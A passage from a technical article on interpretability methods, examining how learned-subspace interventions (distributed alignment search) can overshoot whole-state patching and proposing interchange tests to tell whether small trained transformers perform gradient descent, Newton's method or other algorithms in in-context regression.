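| Matching the source run's distribution over next tokens | 0.91 to 1.06 times T, depending on the model |

Of the 1,168 combinations of task and model, 1,124 had a single direction with an effect clearly above T, and optimizing with cross-entropy found one in 1,096 of them. The choice of loss explains the difference between the rows, because the starting points were the same.

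The first-order theory also made accurate predictions. In tasks with two possible answers, the angle between w and the average change of the state had a median of 79.7 degrees. Measured before any training, this angle predicted the largest possible effect of a single direction to within 2.1 to 5.6 per cent in the median task of each model. (This excludes Gemma-2-9B, which caps its final outputs and fits the theory less well.)

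Copying the whole state may have a smaller effect because the state also carries other information that legitimately shifts the output in the opposite direction. This is plausible for CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the two subjects in a pair, such as "senators" and "minister", differ in more than number. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs that differ only in number. DAS with cross-entropy still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of task and model, by about as much as before.

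Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess either. For facts about cities and other entities, the excess remained in 223 of the 224 cases where it was possible. This push is common to all examples, so held-out data doesn't expose it the way it can expose a direction that fits only its training examples.

One name-completion task had twenty possible names, so the gradient w varied a lot between pairs. No single direction reached T in any model, and the squared error typically ended about 80 per cent away from T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T every time it used 16 directions, so a low score with one direction doesn't rule out exceeding T with more directions.

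### Inside the network

In the six smallest models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two interventions at 18,221 sites, each one token at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

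In one film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the output by 0.09 T, while copying only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. Much of the learned direction's effect came from making the last token attend more to the verb. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, nearly all the excess over the whole-state effect disappeared. Across all sites, freezing attention this way removed 58 per cent of the summed excess but kept 90 per cent of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

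Squared error worked less well here than at the last state. When the target was T, the learned effect ended a median of 0.09 T above the site's own whole-state effect, almost as far above it as with cross-entropy (0.11 T). This makes sense because a single token usually produces only part of T, while the loss trains the subspace to produce all of it. When the researchers used the same loss with G as the target, the learned effects stayed close to G.

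Even an untrained direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole state. Outside the name-completion tasks, the difference of means and the average output gradient gave 0.88 and 0.93 times the summed effect of the whole state. The direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times that effect, as the two-dimensional example would suggest.

### When the output is a number

In regression, squared error is the natural loss, so a search has no reason to push the output beyond the counterfactual value. An overshoot would also be visible in the output error, whereas accuracy can hide it. (At the last state, DAS and whole-state patching both had perfect accuracy in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS moved the log-odds by more than T.)

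The high-level model determines the counterfactual value, but the site may not produce the whole predicted change. Suppose a network stores a residual in two places and each accounts for half of its effect. Copying the whole state at one of them moves the output halfway to the prediction, for a normalised score of 0.75. A learned direction may still score 1. With Δ = (1, 0), w = (0.5, 1.5) and a predicted change of 1, copying the whole state changes the output by 0.5. Copying only along the direction with the largest effect changes it by 1.04, so some other direction changes it by exactly 1. The perfect score would hide that this site accounts for only half of the variable's effect.

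Producing the predicted change also doesn't identify the variable, because many directions can have the same effect. In the original example with w = (1, 1), both (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have an effect of exactly 1. The second moves the state by (0.5, 0.5), so half of its effect comes from a coordinate that doesn't differ between the runs. In a state with hundreds of dimensions, a surface of directions usually gives the predicted change for one pair.

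Comparing the effect of copying a subspace with that of copying the whole state won't always reveal the problem. In the three-unit network from the dispute over illusions, copying the mixture of an unused unit and a silent one has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore say that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the variable's own.

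Using pairs with different output gradients narrows the choice of direction. If the gradient w is (1, 1) in half the pairs and (1, −1) in the other half, the direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Only (1, 0) has an effect of 1 in both. In regression, varying the query x_q gives such pairs, because a residual's effect depends on x_i·x_q.

### Pairs that differ in more than one variable

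In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, the counterfactual output is the source run's own answer, so copying the whole state does no harm. Testing a hypothesis about one intermediate variable usually requires the others to keep their base values, but whole-state patching changes them all.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with facts about entities such as cities. An intervention had to change one attribute, such as the continent, and leave others, such as the language, unchanged. The score averaged the success rates for these two requirements. In Llama2-7B, copying the full state scored 40.5 per cent on new entities and DAS scored 56.5 per cent. Here the higher score suggests that DAS isolated the attribute better, because unwanted changes lower the score.

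Comparing an effect with that of copying the whole state can be misleading, as the regression example with two gradient steps shows. In the hand-built network, exchanging both examples' residuals before the last layer changed the output from 3.0 to 3.25, while copying the example tokens' complete states changed it to 1.75. Both effects, 0.25 and −1.25, are correct for what was exchanged, so their ratio can't be used to judge the search.

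The effects aren't additive here either. Exchanging only the inputs gives 4.0, an effect of 1, so the separate effects of the two parts sum to 1.25, but exchanging both together has an effect of −1.25. The last layer multiplies residuals by inputs, and both change a lot, so the first-order approximation is inaccurate.

Both problems disappear when the two prompts have the same inputs. With the source targets 0 and 3 used earlier, the example tokens differ only in their residuals before the last layer, so exchanging the residuals and copying the whole states both give 3.5. But in a network with two equal steps, an experimenter can't use such pairs to distinguish the residuals from the gradient or the weights. Checking which variable the subspace carries therefore requires pairs with varied inputs, in addition to the shared-input pairs used to check the size of the effect.

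*MIB* shows why the first set isn't enough. It tested Llama-3.1-8B for a carry digit, using pairs of sums that differed only in whether the last digits produced a carry. Both DAS and whole-state patching appeared to find the carry in the middle layers, at the last token. But in these pairs the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer, so the site probably held that digit. With random pairs, the apparent carry variable disappeared.

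*MIB* also includes a task with a real-valued output. For name completion in GPT-2, the high-level model predicts the difference between two log-odds scores from the repeated name and its position:

0.048 + 0.768 · (name signal) + 2.005 · (position signal),

where each signal is 1 or −1. DAS had a mean squared error of 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position, compared with 2.82 and 2.45 for copying the outputs of whole attention heads. DAS did better on both, but the error for the name is still large. Reversing the name signal should change the output by only 1.536. If the network followed the equation exactly, leaving the output unchanged would cost 1.536² = 2.36 on those pairs. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the fit of either one, unless much of the error was already there without an intervention.

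### A three-step check for regression

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to that of whole-state patching. They average shifts in log-odds, which all count as positive when they favour the source's answer. In regression, the predicted changes can be positive or negative, so a plain average could be zero even for a perfect exchange. The slope of the actual change against the predicted one avoids this:

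e = Σ (p − b)(c − b) / Σ (c − b)²,

where b, p and c are again the base, altered and counterfactual outputs. A slope of 1 means that the output moves as far as predicted on average, and 0.5 means that it moves half as far. Replacing p with the output after whole-state patching gives G on the same scale. The pairs should share their inputs, and also their query if the site includes the query token.

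1. **Measure G at the same site.** Calculate an interval by resampling prompts. Inside a network, Tanyel and Ayvaz also copy the site together with one other part of the same layer, subtract the effect of copying that part alone, and use the result as the reference if it is larger. For residuals spread over the examples, it makes sense to copy all the example tokens together.
2. **Report e/G.** If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the search and don't count it as stronger evidence for the site. A ratio below 1 is not a failure in itself, but in regression it can mean that the subspace has too few coordinates.
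3. **Look for effects where the whole state has none.** If e is clearly positive and G isn't, the learned effect is not evidence that the network uses the site.

The interval in the second step can change the conclusion. A published sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b had an effect of 109.8 per cent of T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the training, they got 114.7 per cent, but the interval ran from 85.0 to 137.4, so there was no clear excess over 100 per cent to explain. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a related measure of how much a group of components matters. It treats an estimate above 1 as a sign of a faulty intervention, noise or unstable normalisation, and excludes that group from interpretation.

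The experimenter should also repeat the exchange with later attention weights frozen at their base values. In the hand-built network, the residuals affect only the values that attention passes on, so freezing the attention weights should leave the effect unchanged. If most of the effect disappears, the trained network isn't using the subspace as the hand-built one does. The prediction differs for GD++, because each layer also transforms the inputs, which changes later attention weights.

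Two interventions can have the same slope and still disagree on individual pairs, so the report should also include the mean squared difference between their outputs. These measurements take little compute compared with training a subspace. The original check needs at most five runs with an intervention per test pair, and no gradients. The researchers' software library, OwnEffect, requires two single-token answers per pair, so for a regression network the experimenter has to write the code for these measurements.

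## Testing whether a trained transformer uses gradient descent

Since 2022, researchers have compared small transformers trained on regression tasks with gradient descent. Nearly all of the evidence is observational and comes from comparing the network's outputs with those of known algorithms, or from training probes to read an algorithm's variables from the hidden states. Such evidence can rule an algorithm out but rarely identifies the one the network runs, because different algorithms can share intermediate variables and even give identical outputs.

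### Outputs, weights and probes

The evidence that a trained single layer of linear attention uses gradient descent is very good. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with ten examples and compared it with their hand-built gradient step on 10,000 new prompts. The two networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly. So did the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query, which give the weight vector that each network has in effect computed.

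They then compared the weights, since different algorithms could produce the same predictions. After one rescaling, the trained matrices matched the hand-built ones, and a network that averaged the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. An interchange intervention adds little when an experimenter can identify the algorithm from the weights like this.

Deeper networks matched plain gradient descent less well. A network that applied one trained layer twice did better than two gradient steps. It matched GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs, with one extra tuned parameter. The comparison for a network with five separate layers used ten tuned parameters, a step size and an input transformation for each layer. The fit was again almost perfect, but averaging the weights usually no longer worked. At that depth, the main evidence is that the outputs agree with a fairly flexible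 family of algorithms.

Ahn and colleagues worked out which preconditioner a single layer should learn. If the coordinates of the inputs are independent with variances λ_1 to λ_d, and the prompt has n examples, the best preconditioner is diagonal with entries

1 / ((1 + 1/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ λ_k).

With variances of 1 and 4 and ten examples, the entries are 0.625 and 0.204. With unlimited examples they would be 1 and 0.25, the inverse variances, so the layer takes smaller steps when it has less data. In experiments with three layers, the weights also had the structure that the theory predicts.

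In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary transformers with softmax attention and found that the best-matching algorithm depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares.

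Probes trained on a four-dimensional problem could recover the moment vector b = Σ y_i x_i from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Probes did clearly worse at recovering the moment vector from a control network whose task used the same weight vector in every prompt.

One would expect this order if the network computes the weights from b. Gradient descent uses b, since its first gradient from zero weights is −b divided by the number of examples, but ridge regression, least squares and Newton's method need b too. Even a successful exchange of b therefore wouldn't show which method the network uses. Non-linear probes also did better than linear ones, so a search for a linear subspace might miss part of the encoding.

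### Too fast for plain gradient descent

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* gives the best evidence against plain gradient descent in deep networks. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional inputs and retrained the output layer at every depth, so that each layer gave a prediction. They then found how many iterations of a known algorithm produced the errors most similar to each layer's.

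From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. In a harder version, half the input directions had 100 times the variance of the other half. The transformer then matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to do the same.

Twelve layers can't perform 2,000 steps at one step per layer, so that version of the hypothesis is wrong for this network. The evidence that the network uses Newton's method is weaker, because BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, showed a similar pattern. The researchers claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method uses k + 8 layers for k iterations. A 12-layer network built that way would perform four iterations, so the trained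 network must do something different.

### Results from 2026

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, extended these comparisons to curved functions. Kernel ridge regression predicts a target from the query's similarity to each example, with one coefficient per example. If K holds the similarities between examples and λ is the penalty, Richardson iteration improves the coefficients a by

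a becomes a + η D⁻¹ (y − (K + λI) a).

The bracket is a vector of residuals, and D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of K on its diagonal. Softmax attention already divides each row by its sum, so it supplies this preconditioner. D depends on the prompt's inputs, so in principle an experimenter could exchange it.

The trained 12-layer transformers came closer to the exact solution with each layer. Randomly initialised networks didn't, even with retrained readouts. Yan and colleagues also compared the layers with five solvers, including gradient descent and both plain and preconditioned Richardson iteration, and found that the late layers matched all five about equally well. All five converge to the same solution, and the researchers conclude that the similarity doesn't identify the algorithm. They prove that a transformer can run preconditioned Richardson iteration, but they didn't find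 it in the trained ones.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) argues that a much smaller model uses a closed-form solution. The model has two layers and learns to output the least-squares prediction for 50 noisy points on a line. The least-squares slope is C/V, where C is the covariance of inputs and targets and V is the variance of the inputs. Layer normalisation makes division possible, which attention can't do, by dividing each state by its standard deviation.

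In ten training runs, the correlation between the reciprocal of that standard deviation and 1/V ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 and exceeded 0.9 in only two. Hagiwara analysed one of those two and found that its output followed the least-squares formula almost exactly. Its average squared error was 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had an error of 0.000061, so the error alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Hagiwara argues against gradient descent because two layers are probably too few to carry out enough steps.

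An interchange would test this directly by replacing the standard deviation in the second layer's normalisation, at every token, with its value from a source run. If C is 1 and V changes from 0.8 to 1.25, the slope of the model's predictions should fall from 1.25 to 0.8.

Tests of softmax networks may also need to consider a rival hypothesis, normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before each step. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, trained a softmax layer to imitate one gradient step on a classification task, and they prove that it learns the normalised version instead. If the same happens in regression, an interchange intervention could move the output in the direction that plain gradient descent predicts, but by a different amount.

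There is little evidence about language models. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, describe comparing TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, with one gradient step and with GD++, but they give no result for the comparison. Their measure was the average squared error, which can be nearly the same for different algorithms, as Hagiwara's numbers show.

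One arXiv search, which could easily have missed something, found no published interchange intervention on residuals, gradients or preconditioners in a transformer trained on regression. In the closest experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues set the weight w in small models of y = wx.

### Two networks with identical outputs

For some pairs of algorithms, comparing outputs can never work. As before, let M = Σ x_i x_iᵀ and let c be the step size. Two gradient steps from zero lead to the weights

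(2cI − c²M) b.

Newton's method can solve the same problem by inverting M. It starts from a guess G for the inverse and improves it to 2G − GMG. If the first guess is cI, one iteration gives 2cI − c²M, and multiplying by b gives exactly the weights above. The two methods agree on every prompt and every query. (More generally, k Newton iterations from this guess equal 2^k gradient steps.)

Two layers of linear attention can run either method. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues runs gradient descent. In the Newton version, each token has some spare entries. The first layer writes −(c/2)Mx_j into the spare entries of token j and leaves the targets unchanged. The second layer adds the query token's spare entries to x_q, takes the dot product of the result with each x_i, and sums the targets weighted by these dot products. Multiplying the sum by 2c gives the prediction.

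Between the layers, the query token in the gradient descent network already has the first-step prediction, and the example tokens hold residuals. The Newton network has no prediction at the query token yet, and its example tokens still hold the original targets.

This difference allows a test that requires no learned subspace. The source prompt has the same inputs as the base prompt but different targets. Before the second layer, the experimenter copies the complete states of the example tokens from the source run into the base run and leaves the query token unchanged. In the two-step example with shared inputs, the base output is 3.0 and the source output is 4.5. After the intervention, the gradient descent network gives 3.5, because its query token keeps the base run's first step. The Newton network gives 4.5, because all its information about the targets came from the source. The test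 can distinguish gradient descent from a method that uses the targets only once, but shared inputs prevent it from distinguishing the residuals from the gradient or the weights.

A third network could still pass, because it also gives 3.5. It takes the first gradient step at the query token, but it transforms the query and leaves the examples' targets unchanged. To detect it, the experimenter needs a source run with different inputs and must copy only the coordinate that supposedly holds the residual. If the source has inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and targets −1 and −3, its second-step residuals are 1 and 0.5, the same as in the base run. A network that uses gradient descent should therefore still give 3.0 after the copy. The third network gives 0.25, because its copied coordinate holds the source's targets.

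The table gives the predictions of five methods. The second prompt is the source from the two-step example, with inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1) and targets −1 and 3. GD++ has γ = 0.1, and the fixed preconditioner has 0.5 and 0.25 on its diagonal.

| Method | Base prompt | Second prompt | Example states copied | Residual coordinate copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain gradient steps | 3.0 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
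| Two steps of GD++ | 2.81 | 1.423 | 3.215 | 2.81 |
| Two steps with a fixed preconditioner | 2.375 | 0.75 | 2.625 | 1.875 |
| One Newton iteration | 3.0 | 1.25 | 4.5 | −5.25 |
| Ridge regression with a penalty of 1/3 | 3.0 | 1.421 | 4.5 | −5.25 |

The last two rows assume that the network uses the targets only in its last layer, so the coordinate in the final column holds the target.

### A full test of a two-layer model

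1. **Train the models.** Use two layers of linear attention with some spare entries per token, ten-dimensional inputs and 20 examples per prompt. Train ten copies from different random starts, because Hagiwara's runs differed so much. Each prompt should have its own input covariance. If M is always close to the same multiple of the identity, every method in the table predicts roughly a constant times b·x_q, and the rivals are hard to separate.

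2. **Fit the rivals to unaltered runs.** Gradient descent gets two step sizes, GD++ also gets its input transformations, Newton's method gets a starting guess, and ridge regression gets a penalty. Two symmetric preconditioners for ten-dimensional inputs have 110 free numbers, so the fit needs thousands of prompts and a separate set for measuring the error. Then freeze all these values. The remaining error is each rival's noise floor, and a rival that predicts ordinary outputs badly is already out. Given the results of von Oswald and colleagues, that may well happen to plain gradient descent, leaving GD++ as the serious candidate.

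3. **Copy the example tokens' states.** The site is all the example tokens between the two layers, and each pair shares its inputs and query. Use pairs on which the rivals' predictions differ by at least five times the typical error in unaltered runs. Nothing in this step is learned, so a poor result can't come from a failed search.

4. **Learn the residual's direction.** Run distributed alignment search for a single direction, shared by all example tokens, with the squared error as the loss. Vary the inputs, targets and queries. Each surviving rival gets its own search with the same number of pairs and random starts. The test pairs should include sources with equal residuals but different targets, and sources with equal targets but different residuals.

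5. **Exchange the gradient and the preconditioner.** The bottom row of the second layer's value-key matrix holds the gradient in the hand-built network. Exchanging it between the two original prompts gives 1.75 under plain gradient descent. The same exchange gives 2.25 in the Newton network, where the row holds b. To test the input transformation in GD++, the experimenter exchanges the upper rows of the first layer's matrix instead. In the second layer, those rows change only input entries that nothing reads afterwards. For a fixed preconditioner, the experimenter has to edit the weights. A softmax model has no such matrix, so there the test relies on steps 3 and 4.

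The main measure is the normalised score, reported with its noise floor and the slope of actual changes against predicted changes. Prompts with very uneven curvature need a separate score. A learned direction also has to do better than directions found by searching for deliberately false predictions.

These results would reject the rivals:

- Plain gradient descent fails if copying the example states gives the source's own answer, or if sources with equal residuals but different targets change the output.
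- A fixed preconditioner fails if editing it doesn't change the output as predicted. It also fails if one matrix can't fit prompts with different covariances.
- GD++ fails if exchanging the upper rows of the first layer's matrix has no effect on pairs for which it predicts a clear change.
- Newton's method, in the form above, fails if the output stops short of the source's answer when the example states are copied.
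- Ridge regression fails on ordinary prompts if no single penalty fits them. In the table, a network that outputs 3.0 and 1.25 can't be using ridge regression, because the first output requires a penalty of 1/3 and the second then has to be 1.421.

If copying the example states leaves the output at its base value, all five descriptions are wrong. In that case, the query token must have received all the information needed to produce the output before the second layer.

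### Calibration

Before testing a trained model, the experimenter should run the whole procedure on networks with known algorithms. The first is the hand-built gradient descent network, with a random rotation applied to its states and undone in the weights, so that the residual no longer has its own coordinate. The search should find the residual's direction and score 1, apart from rounding errors. If it doesn't, a failure on a trained model is little evidence that the model doesn't use gradient descent.

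The hand-built Newton network is a stricter check because it has the same outputs but should fail the test for gradient descent. The learned search can wrongly let it pass. On the shared-input pair, copying the targets completely gives an output of 4.5. But the search can choose a direction 54.7 degrees from the target's coordinate, tilted towards a spare entry that the second layer ignores. Swapping values along that direction moves each target only a third of the way, and the output is then 3.5, the value gradient descent predicts.

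Step 3 detects this imitation because, under gradient descent, the learned exchange and the whole-state copy must agree on pairs with shared inputs. Varying the covariance also helps. The required fraction depends on M, so a direction that moves the targets a third of the way would be wrong for most other prompts.

A trained network with a known algorithm would be a useful third case. The chain-of-thought transformers of Huang and colleagues come close, because their training loss compares every update the network writes with the correct change in the weights. If one weight vector written in the base run is replaced with the corresponding vector from the source run, the network should continue from the new vector, using the base run's examples.

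The last calibration network is an untrained copy of the model. There is no reason to expect its raw outputs to resemble regression predictions, so the experimenter should retrain its output layer, as Yan and colleagues did for their random networks, and then repeat every search. A trained model has to do clearly better than this copy, and the experimenter should set the required margin before looking at the trained model's results.

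### What a pass would establish

If a trained model passes the interchange test for GD++ and fails it for every rival algorithm, then on the tested prompts its second layer uses a quantity at the example tokens that behaves like the GD++ residual, and its first layer supplies the right value. None of the observational studies of multi-layer networks has established this much. The model may still switch to another method outside the tested range of inputs, such as for larger weights or fewer examples.

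The result also applies only to the layer boundary where the exchange was made. A 12-layer model has 11 such boundaries, and finding a residual at one of them doesn't show that every layer performs a gradient step. The 12-layer network that matched Newton's method made its fastest progress in its middle layers, and its last layers had almost nothing left to correct.

Large language models differ even more from two-layer regression models. They read numbers as text, use softmax attention and layer normalisation, and learn from ordinary writing instead of random regression problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* cites one study that found that in-context learning in language models is similar to fine-tuning by gradient descent, and another that argues real language models don't work this way. Even if a two-layer regression model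 passed the interchange test, that wouldn't settle the disagreement.
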